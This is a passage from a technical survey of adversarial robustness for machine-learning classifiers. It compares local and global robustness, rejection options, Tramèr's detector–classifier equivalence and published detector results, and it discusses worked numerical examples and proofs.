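That retreat works if the failing points lie away from the natural inputs, but they may not. Suppose handwriting shades continuously from 5s into 3s, so that the natural inputs form a connected set. The argument with open sets then applies inside that set. If a classifier accepts all natural inputs and uses both labels, there is a natural input at which it isn't robust at any radius. Allowing ⊥ on altered inputs doesn't help, because the neighbours with the conflicting label are also natural inputs, which the classifier accepts.

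Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training examples. Under mild continuity conditions, the radius shrinks to 0 as the training set grows wherever both labels can occur for the same input. Accuracy can still be high when this happens. For example, if the best possible error rate is 1%, a classifier that copies the single nearest example tends towards 98% accuracy.

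### Constant labels and correct labels

Strict local robustness doesn't require a correct label, as the panda labelled "gibbon" showed earlier. In *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a study of decision trees under attack, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call a classifier stable at an input if no allowed change to the input alters the label it assigns, and robust only if that label is also correct.

Certificates have the same limitation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that ignores its input and always gives one class an expected score of 0.75. Randomized smoothing labels many noisy copies of an input and computes a certified radius from how often the most common label appears. With two classes, a 75% share yields a radius of about 0.67 times the standard deviation of the noise, so this useless classifier would receive that certificate at every input.

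Measuring astuteness closes this gap on a test set, where researchers know the true labels. The gap still matters for inputs whose true labels nobody has checked, including everything a system receives after deployment.

### What a finite test set can show

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) describes the usual practice as checking local robustness at each input in a finite set. If the inputs are a random sample, this supports a statistical conclusion. For example, if none of 1,000 independently drawn natural inputs has an adversarial example, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of all natural inputs have one. But the bound never reaches zero, and it holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution.

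Testing on a small sample can also be misleading. In the earlier example, Classifier 1, which switches from A to B at 2, fails at ε = 1.25 on the quarter of class A above 0.75. A test on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 finds no failures, but shifting each input up by 0.1 produces one failure in four.

Calzavara and colleagues propose a measure called resilience to deal with this. An input x is resilient if the classifier is robust at x and stable at every input in a neighbourhood N(x), which stands for the other inputs the test set might have contained. They require only stability at the neighbours because nobody knows the neighbours' correct labels.

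Let N(x) contain everything within η of x, with the attacker's changes measured with the same distance function. An attacker who starts up to η away from x and moves by up to ε can reach anything within η + ε of x. Resilience is then equivalent to a correct label at x plus strict local robustness at the larger radius η + ε. With η = 0.1 in the example, the combined radius is 1.35, so 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 pass but 0.7 fails. The measured share drops from 100% to 75%, which happens to be the true share in this example. But a natural input farther than η from every test input remains unchecked.

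Calzavara and colleagues then tested how much ordinary robustness figures vary. They trained ensembles of seven decision trees on three small medical and biological datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. They replaced each test input with a random neighbour, repeated this 100 times, and kept the cases where accuracy stayed roughly the same. On breast cancer data with neighbourhoods of 0.07, the accuracy of a normally trained ensemble ranged from 94.1% to 95.6%, while the share of robust inputs ranged from 90.4% to 95.6%. On diabetes data with neighbourhoods of 0.03, the share of robust inputs for an ensemble trained to resist attacks ranged from 66.9% to 72.7%.

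These are the extremes of 100 draws, and the test sets are small. The diabetes figures differ by multiples of about 0.65 percentage points, which implies a test set of roughly 150 cases, so the gap is about nine patients. The replacement inputs are random alterations of real patients, and some may not be realistic.

A comparison of single trees on the breast cancer data is more striking. With neighbourhoods of 0.05, the results for trees of depth 5 were:

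| Training | Accuracy | Robust | Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| To resist attacks | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |

The tree trained to resist attacks is more robust but clearly less resilient. The resilience figures are lower bounds from a cautious analysis, but in an exact check of the random neighbours, real failures accounted for the whole drop in both rows.

Since resilience amounts to robustness over a somewhat larger region, a likely explanation is that training pushed the boundary just past the radius used in training. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) warn of this kind of overfitting in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they compared a network trained on adversarial examples with one trained to minimize a provable bound on its loss. The first had the lower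 robust error at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 (38% against 43%) but the higher at 8/255 (92% against 73%). Of 22 conference papers they looked at, 12 reported results at only one radius.

Results may not carry over between test sets either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in their random training seed. Networks with better-than-average certified robustness on one test set may lose that advantage on another.

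### The system receives only the altered input

Even after a perfect test result, a deployed system receives each input x̃ without information about whether an attacker altered it or what the original x was. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) therefore separates certification after training, which evaluates a finished model, from certification at inference time, which attaches a certificate to each prediction. It calls work that focuses only on certification after training "overly narrow".

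Global robustness with rejection gives a guarantee for this situation. Suppose that F is globally robust with ⊥ at radius ε and labels a natural input x correctly, so F(x) = y. Then:

F(x̃) = y or F(x̃) = ⊥, for every x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

This follows from the definition. The classifier accepts x, so every input within ε of x must either get the same label, y, or be rejected (⊥).

A useful equation follows. An attacker can never get a wrong label where a globally robust classifier was right to begin with, so Tramèr's measure simplifies at every radius up to ε:

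robust risk with detection = P(F(x) ≠ y)

The right-hand side is the ordinary error rate with rejections counted as errors, so a tester can estimate the risk under attack from unaltered images, without searching for attacks. If the classifier mislabels 2% of natural inputs and rejects 8%, that risk is 10%.

Leino and colleagues trained a network on MNIST that returns ⊥ wherever it can't guarantee a constant label within an ℓ2 distance of 1.58. It labelled 63% of the test digits correctly. By the midpoint argument given earlier, the network is globally robust at twice that distance, 3.16, so no change of up to 3.16 can give a correctly labelled digit a wrong label. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 37% of test digits.

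Calzavara and colleagues show how to obtain the same kind of guarantee from an existing classifier. Their analysis finds a part of the input space where the classifier is guaranteed to be stable, and a wrapper returns ⊥ everywhere else. On a dataset of RNA sequences, an ensemble trained to resist attacks was 75.0% accurate, and 71.3% of the test inputs were both classified correctly and inside the stable part. An attacker who may change one feature by up to 0.07 can therefore force a wrong label on at most 28.7% of the test inputs, compared with the 25.0% that the ensemble mislabelled without an attack.

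The radius of the run-time check affects which original inputs are protected. For Classifier 1 and a radius of ε = 1.2, the earlier construction answers only where the label is constant within ε/2 = 0.6, so it rejects everything from 1.4 to 2.6. Requiring a constant label within the full 1.2 rejects everything from 0.8 to 3.2, including a fifth of the natural inputs.

The stricter check lowers coverage, but its guarantee holds whether or not the original input x would itself have passed. If x̃ passes, Classifier 1 gives x and x̃ the same label, because x lies within 1.2 of x̃. Suppose the task later produces a class A input at 1.5, and an attacker moves it to 2.7. The check at 0.6 accepts 2.7 as B. The theorem does not rule this out, because it protects only originals that the classifier accepts, and the classifier rejects 1.5. The check at 1.2 rejects 2.7.

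The same difference appears with confidence thresholds. Under the asymmetric condition that Athavale and colleagues relax, a confident answer at x̃ is enough to establish the label of x. Their symmetric version also requires a confident answer at x. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes its confidence-based property as making inputs that get a high-confidence label immune to small attacks.

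In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe checking the received input as a now-standard use of certificates. They point out that the check must cover the changes that lead from x̃ back to x. With ordinary distances such as ℓ2, these changes are the same size in both directions, but if an attacker can insert words into a text, the defender has to check word deletions.

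In the paper's main ImageNet experiment, the full check used randomized smoothing, which needed 1,950 runs of the network to certify one photograph. The paper replaces it with a faster test that needs one run. This test is tuned on unaltered data so that, on average, at most a chosen share α of inputs pass with a label that an attack has flipped. With α at 5%, the faster test approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for the full check. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it holds on average over many inputs rather than for every attacked input.

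### What the run-time guarantee leaves open

The theorem requires the classifier to label the original input x correctly. If it mislabels x, global robustness guarantees that every altered version within ε gets the same wrong label or ⊥. If it rejects x, an altered version may get a wrong label. For example, a classifier that outputs A for inputs up to 0.5, B for inputs from 1.9, and ⊥ in between is globally robust at any radius below 1.4. It rejects the natural input 0.9, which belongs to class A, but an attacker who adds 1 to that input gets the label B.

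The guarantee also doesn't cover changes larger than ε. With the check at 0.6 above, an attacker can move the natural input 1 by 1.7 to 2.7, which gets the label B and a valid certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrates this on images, using changes that are large in ℓp distance but hard to see. The certified classifier returns a wrong label with a strong certificate.

The definition also doesn't require the classifier to reject meaningless inputs. An image of static may get the label "panda" as long as no accepted neighbour within ε has a different label. Even if training makes the classifier reject only inputs unlike the data, as Leino and colleagues hope, it may still accept many of those inputs.

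Cullen and colleagues conclude from gaps like these that a certificate at a received input doesn't show that the label is correct or that no attack took place. Both points are right. Their stronger claim, that a certificate implies no inherent security, is harder to accept because, as they grant, a certificate of radius ε at x̃ proves that the attack didn't change the answer if the attacker can't exceed ε. They also say that the only reliable, actionable information from current techniques is the absence of a certificate, which is a decent argument for returning ⊥ when a certificate is absent.

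### Whether inputs far from the data matter

A good objection to these arguments is that local robustness is exactly the definition of adversary-free if it applies around every natural input, whether or not it is in a test set, requires the correct label there, and allows ⊥ on altered inputs. Pairs of conflicting inputs elsewhere do no harm if no attacker can reach them from a natural input. Global robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for being adversary-free. Classifier 1 is adversary-free at 0.9 even though it has conflicting pairs at every radius, all of them around 2. "Always ⊥" has no conflicting pairs but isn't adversary-free at any radius.

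Nobody has a list of the natural inputs. There are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a training set contains tens of thousands of them. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* gives three reasons against relying on an inferred distribution: the inference rests on a negligible fraction of the space, an improbable input can still occur, and the data may drift over time. The first and third are serious, but the second has little force against a definition that covers the distribution's whole support, since the support includes improbable inputs.

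Drift can make an adversary-free classifier vulnerable. In the example, Classifiers 1 and 2 are both adversary-free at ε = 0.9. If the task starts producing class A inputs at 1.4, perhaps because someone installed a different sensor, both classifiers label them correctly. But an attacker who adds 0.7 to such an input gets B from Classifier 1 and ⊥ from Classifier 2. Classifier 2 remains adversary-free because it rejects inputs from 1.5 to 2.5, which seemed pointless when no natural input was near that band.

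Averaging a local robustness measure over the data distribution doesn't avoid the problem, because estimating the average requires samples from the same unknown distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) calls such an average "global robustness". For some tasks, it may be possible to write down which inputs can't occur, such as impossible combinations of answers on a form. Izza and Marques-Silva suggest this as future work, but it is hard to imagine such a rule for photographs.

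Calzavara and colleagues argue that global properties which ignore the data distribution are sound but overly conservative. They cite earlier experiments in which a global stability property held only for models trained specifically to satisfy it. Their objection is fair when stability is required over the whole space, but it is weaker for classifiers that can reject, because rejecting a band that contains no natural inputs does not reduce coverage. Classifier 3 combines global robustness with full coverage in this way, although this does not show that training can find such a classifier.

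### Which form of the claim holds

Whether local robustness describes an adversary-free classifier depends on where it must hold and what it requires there:

| Local requirement at radius ε | Same as adversary-free? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constant label around every possible input | No | On a connected space, only constant classifiers meet it |
| Constant label around every natural input | No | The label may be wrong, and the requirement excludes adversary-free classifiers that reject some altered inputs |
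| Correct label at every test input, and that label or ⊥ around it | No | Other natural inputs may fail |
| Correct label at every natural input, and that label or ⊥ around it | Yes | This is the definition |

A local definition can therefore describe an adversary-free classifier, but checks at a finite set of known inputs can't establish that a classifier is adversary-free unless something else connects those inputs to the rest of the support. Global robustness with rejection is one such connection, because it can be proved without a list of natural inputs. It still doesn't prove that a classifier is adversary-free, because that requires a correct label on every natural input, and testing a sample can only estimate how often the classifier labels natural inputs correctly.

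## Proofs that relate rejecting altered inputs to classifying them

On the number line, allowing rejection doubled the largest possible radius, from half the class separation to all of it. Tramèr proves that the same factor of two relates robustness with rejection to robustness without it for every classifier, not only for the best possible one. From a classifier that gives no wrong label within ε of an input, one can build another that gives the correct label everywhere within ε/2, and a second construction does the reverse. Neither construction needs more training data, but both require a search that nobody knows how to do efficiently for neural networks.

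### Removing the reject option

Tramèr calls a classifier with a reject option a detector. Let g be a detector and x̂ an input that an attacker may have altered. The new classifier always answers, and it works as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g gives a label, answer with that label.
2. If g returns ⊥, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and answer with its label.
3. If there is no such input, answer with a random label.

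To see why this works, take a natural input x with true label y. Suppose that g labels x correctly and gives every input within ε of x either y or ⊥. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If g accepts x̂, it must give the label y. If g rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that can be:

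d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ also lies within ε of x, and its label must be y. The new classifier can therefore fail at radius ε/2 only on natural inputs where g fails at radius ε. If g's robust risk with detection is β at radius ε, the new classifier's robust risk is at most β at radius ε/2. Its error on unaltered inputs doesn't rise, because it copies every label g gives.

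Classifier 3 from the number line accepts only natural inputs. It labels those from 0 to 1 as A and those from 3 to 4 as B, and it gives no wrong label after changes of up to ε = 1.8. If an attacker moves the natural input 1 to 1.9, Classifier 3 rejects it. The search then covers inputs within ε/2 = 0.9 of 1.9, from 1.0 to 2.8. The only accepted input in that range is 1.0, so the answer is A. If the attacker moves 1 to 2.1 instead, the search covers 1.2 to 3.0 and wrongly returns B, but this change of 1.1 is larger than ε/2.

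### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares this construction to a standard way of repairing garbled messages. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that 000 and 111 are the only valid words. Noise must flip all three bits to turn one valid word into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can also repair an invalid word by choosing the nearest valid one, but this is only reliable for one error. If the sender sent 000 and noise flipped two bits to give 011, the receiver would wrongly choose 111.

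Natural inputs correspond to a code's valid words, the attacker to noise, and outputting ⊥ to reporting an error without correcting it. One difference is that an engineer can choose a code's valid words to be far apart, while the classification task determines where the natural inputs lie.

### Adding a reject option

The reverse construction is the same one that gave a globally robust classifier earlier. It takes a classifier h that always answers, searches within ε/2 of the received input for another input that h labels differently, and returns ⊥ if it finds one.

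Suppose h gives the label y to everything within ε/2 of a natural input x. The detector then accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result, both inputs must have the same label as the point halfway between them, as before, so the altered input also gets y.

Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof needs the halfway point to exist. It exists for images with continuous pixel values under ℓ2 or ℓ∞, but not for the three-bit code, where distance is the number of flipped bits. Majority voting corrects one flipped bit, and because distances are whole numbers, it is also robust at a radius of 1.5. The result would then imply a detector robust at a radius of 3, but flipping all three bits turns 000 into 111, which the detector has to accept. The proof for removing the reject option needs only the triangle inequality, so it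 works for any distance.

For two classes, the reverse construction is a special case of Chen and colleagues' bound on rejected bands. Setting their band width δ to 1/2 and α to 0 gives ε′ = ε/2.

Applying both constructions in turn also connects local and global robustness. Removing the reject option from a detector that is robust only around natural inputs, then adding one back, gives a detector whose robust risk with detection at ε is no higher than the original's. The new detector is also globally robust with ⊥ at ε, provided the search in step 2 follows a fixed rule. For example, Classifier 2 satisfies only the local definition at ε = 1.2. Choosing the nearest accepted input turns it into a classifier that switches labels at 2. Adding rejection back then gives a wider rejected band than before, from 1.4 to 2.6, and every natural input keeps its correct label.

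### What the constructions cost

For a neural network, checking every input within ε/2 is an intractable optimization problem, so Tramèr doesn't offer either construction as a practical defence. But even a crude search can stop once it finds an accepted input. If g is as robust as its designers claim, that input has the correct label. If the label is wrong, the input is an adversarial example within ε of x, and the claim is false at x.

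An approximate search is riskier in the reverse construction, because if it misses a conflicting neighbour, the detector accepts an input it should reject. Chen and colleagues' defence, CPR, has this risk because it replaces the exhaustive search with a few steps of gradient descent, ten for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The reverse construction also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The detector accepts an unaltered input only if h's label is constant within ε/2, so its accuracy on these inputs equals h's robust accuracy at ε/2. If h labels 95% of unaltered inputs correctly but has only 60% robust accuracy at ε/2, the detector labels 60% correctly and rejects or mislabels the other 40%. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this loss by searching a smaller region. Against attacks of 8/255, the theorem requires a search radius of 4/255, but they used about 1.4/255, chosen so that the system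 would reject only about 5% of correctly classified images.

Neither construction changes how much data a classifier needs, because both use a finished model and add computation only when an input arrives. Results about what is possible for any classifier, however slow, therefore carry over to detectors, but results about what is possible with limited computing don't. Suppose that on some task every classifier with an ordinary error of at most α has a robust risk of at least β at radius ε. Then every detector with an ordinary error of at most α has a robust risk with detection of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 for the detector's radius, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

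### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to check claims about detectors. Suppose one paper reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and another reports a detector with 90% at 8/255. Apart from computing time, the two claims are equivalent. Readers would doubt the first, because the best classifier at the time reached about 79% at 4/255, but they might believe the second because detection sounds easier.

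Some of the 14 detector papers reported a robust error directly. Others reported a false-positive rate, the share of unaltered inputs that the detector rejects, and a false-negative rate, the share of attacks that it misses. For these, Tramèr used the bound

robust risk with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error rate

The sum counts some inputs twice, so it can understate the strength of a claim. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% against ℓ2 changes of up to 4, which add up to 44% and leave an accuracy of at least 56%. If those rates are right, removing the reject option gives a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at radius 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

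The CIFAR-10 comparisons were:

| Distance | Detector's radius ε | Accuracy claimed at ε, rejection allowed | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| ℓ2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

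Across CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), 12 of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than the best one known. Tramèr describes these implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most but not all of them. One ImageNet detector led the best known classifier by only 7% to 5%. An MNIST detector had a claimed score of at least 74%, where the best classifier had 0%. Its ℓ2 radius of 8.9 exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often swap one natural digit for another.

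Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which didn't account for the rejection rule. Some had tried adaptive attacks, but probably not strong enough ones. The theorem doesn't show that any of the claims are false, because slow classifiers might be more robust than fast ones. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely with current methods. On one artificial task, other researchers had proved that greater robustness requires more data, however much computing is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so a lack of computing doesn't seem to limit its robustness.

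Stronger attacks broke many early detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, including three of the 14 detectors. One of the three, by Li and colleagues, is in the last row of the table. An attack that copied the internal features of an image from another class succeeded against it every time, using perturbations of 8/255 instead of the 26/255 in the claim.

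Another of the three, by Roth and colleagues, is the only CIFAR-10 detector in the table whose claim looked plausible (66% against 79%). It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift too much. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even with the noise added, and the detector caught none of them. So a claim that fails Tramèr's check is suspect, but passing the check isn't evidence that a detector works.

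The check still applies to new papers such as *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which adds a detector to a classifier with 55.88% robust accuracy and reports that the combined system correctly labels or rejects 83.08% of attacked images. To compare that figure with a classifier's robust accuracy at half the radius, one would first have to subtract the share of unaltered images that the system rejects or mislabels.

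For certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proven, classifiers and detectors nearly matched. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both radii doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr takes this as support for the factor of two, but admits that the comparison means less here because an unlimited search could certify any robust classifier. A slow classifier with better certificates therefore wouldn't be surprising.

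The detector's 37% also depended on the method used to prove it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) gave networks several reject outputs instead of one and improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5%. A network with a single reject output and one extra layer can compute the same function, but the extra layer loosens the computed bounds, so at least part of the gain comes from making robustness easier to prove.

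### Whether rejection helps

Tramèr concludes that a reject option "does not help robustness (or at least, not much)". The theorem supports a narrower claim, closer to the one in the paper's abstract, that rejecting altered inputs and classifying them are nearly equivalent problems if we ignore how much computation they require.

A factor of two in radius can make a large difference to robust accuracy. In the table, the comparison classifier for ℓ2 has robust accuracy of 66% at radius 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2, so its accuracy at 1.7 must be between 10% and 30%. Adding a reject option with an exhaustive search would give a detector with 66% at 1.7, at least twice as high. However, the detector would also label only 66% of unaltered images correctly. Where classes are close together, as some are in image datasets, doubling the radius may be the only way to cover the changes that matter.

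Rejection is also worth considering because it can take less computation. A detector may need only one run of a network, while the equivalent classifier needs the intractable search. An operator who can send rejected inputs to a person has no reason to run that search. The theorem shows that a good detector contains the information needed to label altered inputs correctly, but not that anyone can extract it in a reasonable time.

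The attacker's computing power also matters, because the robust risk counts every altered input that exists, even if no attacker could find it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which each input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can compute efficiently. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match its content. An attacker with limited computing power can't forge a signature, so the classifier rejects any content they alter, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one and get a wrong label accepted. This detector therefore isn't robust by Tramèr's measure, and the theorem doesn't give a robust classifier from it, even though rejection stops every attacker who is likely to exist.

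The task is artificial, since photographs don't come with digital signatures. Garg and colleagues also construct a different task where a classifier that must always answer resists computationally limited attackers but not unlimited ones, so a classifier can exploit an attacker's limits without rejecting inputs.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) defines detection and mitigation as games between a defender and an attacker who both have limited computing power. It proves that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks with many acceptable outputs, it constructs a case where mitigation is possible and detection is not, under cryptographic assumptions. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a 2026 revision, proves that on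 generative tasks a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed model. This weakens the general presumption that extra computing at that stage can't provide robustness, though it doesn't settle the question for image classifiers.

Tramèr's proof also doesn't cover attacks whose size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker may place a sticker over one small square of an image. One small sticker can't make two such changes in opposite corners, so the search for an accepted input could reach an image that the original attacker couldn't, and the detector might mislabel it.

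### Rejecting more inputs with a fixed boundary

Tramèr's reverse construction loses accuracy on unaltered inputs because it rejects some of them. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove a similar trade-off for two classes with known probability distributions. They keep the decision boundary fixed and vary only the region in which the classifier rejects inputs. The nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it accepts and mislabels. Extending the rejection region on both sides of the boundary raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error.

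The proof depends only on the inputs that the classifier newly rejects. Among these, unaltered inputs that had the correct label now count as errors, while those with a wrong label already did. The altered ones that had a wrong label no longer count as adversarial errors. No other input changes status.

In the paper's example, inputs are positive numbers. They follow an exponential distribution with rate 1.5 in one class and 0.5 in the other, and both classes are equally common. The attacker shifts the rates to 1.2 and 0.7. A boundary at about 1.1 reproduces the paper's nominal error of 31% without rejection. The effect of rejecting everything from 0.8 to 1.4 can be calculated directly:

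| | No rejection | Rejects 0.8 to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs mislabelled | 31% | 23% |
| Unaltered inputs rejected | 0% | 18% |
| Nominal error | 31% | 40% |
| Adversarial error | 40% | 31% |

The classifier gives fewer wrong labels, but its nominal error rises because rejections outnumber the mistakes they prevent. At a given nominal error, robustness depends on where the rejected region lies. Al Makdah and colleagues derive conditions that the best region must satisfy when inputs are single numbers. In their example, the best region gives a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary region with the same nominal error.

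They conclude that abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening ordinary performance. This holds only if natural inputs occur in the newly rejected region, which the theorem doesn't state. Widening Classifier 2's band from 1.5–2.5 to 1–3 rejects no natural input except possibly the endpoints, so the nominal error stays at zero while the radius with rejection allowed rises from 1.5 to 2. The exponential distributions leave no such gap between the classes, because both classes can produce any positive number.

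The proof also keeps the distribution of altered inputs fixed while the rejected region grows, but a real attacker could respond by aiming for inputs the classifier still accepts. Enlarging the region can't help such an attacker, but it may not hurt either, so the adversarial error might stay the same while the nominal error rises. Al Makdah and colleagues also found the trade-off on MNIST, in four classifiers with varying confidence thresholds and ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. However, the attack aimed only to cause a misclassification, not to exceed the confidence threshold. They leave open whether moving the boundary and the rejected region together would give a better trade-off.

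## Proofs for attackers who are not limited to small changes

Every definition so far limits the attacker to changes of size ε, but some attackers have no reason to stay within that limit. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), cite spammers who get explicit pictures past a filter with obvious distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle laid over the image. Rejection still makes guarantees possible against such attackers, but each guarantee needs another assumption to replace the limit on the size of changes.

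### Large moves in a network's feature space

A neural network turns an image x into a list of numbers F(x), its features, and its last layer uses them to pick a label. A change to the image too small to see can move the features a long way. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) models this with an attacker who can move F(x) any distance, but only along a random direction (or within a random subspace of a few dimensions). The attacker knows the network, the image and the random direction or subspace. Because the image has barely changed, its correct label stays the same. Only a wrong label counts as an error, so the classifier can reject the altered input without penalty.

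Balcan and colleagues prove that any classifier that must label every input has at least one class where, for nearly all inputs, close to half or more of the possible directions lead to a wrong label. The proof starts with a ball around the origin of the feature space, so large that nearly all natural inputs sit close to its centre relative to its radius. At least one label covers no more than half of the ball. Recentring the ball on an input of that class shifts it very little relative to its radius, so the new ball contains almost the same points, and a random point in it has a different label with probability close to 1/2 or higher. Picking that random point amounts to picking a random direction and then a distance, and the attacker controls the distance. The argument does not depend on the distance between the classes.

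A rejected band along the decision boundary doesn't help either, because the attacker can jump over it. Balcan and colleagues instead accept only inputs close to the training data. Their rule finds the nearest training example in feature space, returns its label if the distance is below a threshold τ, and otherwise returns ⊥. An attack now succeeds only if the random line passes within τ of a training example from another class. If that example is 10τ away, the probability is about 6% with two features and 0.5% with three, and it keeps falling roughly tenfold with each further feature. With m training examples, N features and a distance of at least r to any example of another class, the probability of a wrong label is at most about

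m · (cτ/r)^(N−1)

for some constant c. The bound is useful only if τ is much smaller than r, so the classes must be well separated in feature space. To avoid rejecting many natural inputs, the rule also needs each class to form dense clusters. If nearly all of a class fits into balls of radius τ/2 that are each likely enough to contain a training example, everything in those balls lies within τ of one.

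This gap between rejecting and answering looks much larger than Tramèr's factor of two. Tramèr's construction works by searching the inputs from which the attacker could have started. A defender who knew the random direction could do the same here by searching along the line for an accepted point, but one who didn't know it would have to search the whole space.

Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and one random direction per attack. They trained the network by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of similar images together and pushes others apart. In some runs they also deleted training examples that lay within about τ of an example from another class. With features trained on labelled images, the results were:

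| Rule | Unaltered images mislabelled | Attacked images mislabelled | Unaltered images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, always answers | 5.6% | 100% | none |
| Nearest neighbour, τ = 3 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, τ = 2 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 3, with deletions | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| τ = 2, with deletions | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The linear classifier's 100% is expected, because a random line almost always crosses a flat boundary. In the last row, the error would be at most 8.1% even if every rejection of an unaltered image counted as an error, as in Tramèr's measure. The result depends heavily on the features. With features from a network trained without labels, the same settings rejected 49.9% of unaltered images.

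These error rates come from an exact calculation, so if it finds no wrong label along a direction, none exists. But the calculation covers only random directions in feature space, and an attacker who alters pixels can steer the features, as the attack on Li and colleagues' detector did. Balcan and colleagues extend their theorem to directions that aren't uniformly random, but the bound on the error grows in proportion to how concentrated the directions are, so it gives no protection against an attacker who can choose the direction.

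### Arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about how the attacker changes an input. The learner receives n labelled training examples from a distribution P and trains a classifier h. An attacker who knows everything, including h, then supplies n test inputs of any kind. The learner sees all of them, without labels, before deciding which to reject. A single function f from a known class C of classifiers determines the correct label of every training and test input. The correct label of a test input is therefore the one f gives it, whatever input the attacker started from.

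The guarantee limits the share of test inputs that the classifier accepts and mislabels, and the share of unaltered inputs from P that it rejects. It can't limit rejections of test inputs in general, because if the attacker replaces them all with nonsense, rejecting all of them may be right. But the share of test inputs that the classifier rejects is at most its rejection rate on unaltered inputs plus the share that the attacker altered.

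The learner needs to see the test inputs before choosing its rule, because an attacker who finds one input that a fixed rule accepts and mislabels can submit it n times, for an error rate of 100%. A learner that sees the whole batch can detect this repetition. For example, suppose f gives label 1 inside some unknown interval of the number line and 0 elsewhere, and every training example has label 0. The interval must then fit into one of the gaps between training examples (or beyond the outermost ones). The learner can reject the test inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them and answer 0 everywhere else. It then makes at most k errors and rejects no training example.

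Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes:

1. Train h to fit all the training labels.
2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected. (Here ε is an error rate and not a distance.)
3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
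4. If there is none, stop and use h to label everything that remains.

The error rate is at most ε because f belongs to C and agrees with h on the training examples. If h still mislabelled more than ε of the test inputs, f would qualify as c and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. Each round rejects more than ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the final rule is built from few classifiers. Because this rule also accepts all n training examples, it probably accepts nearly all other inputs from P.

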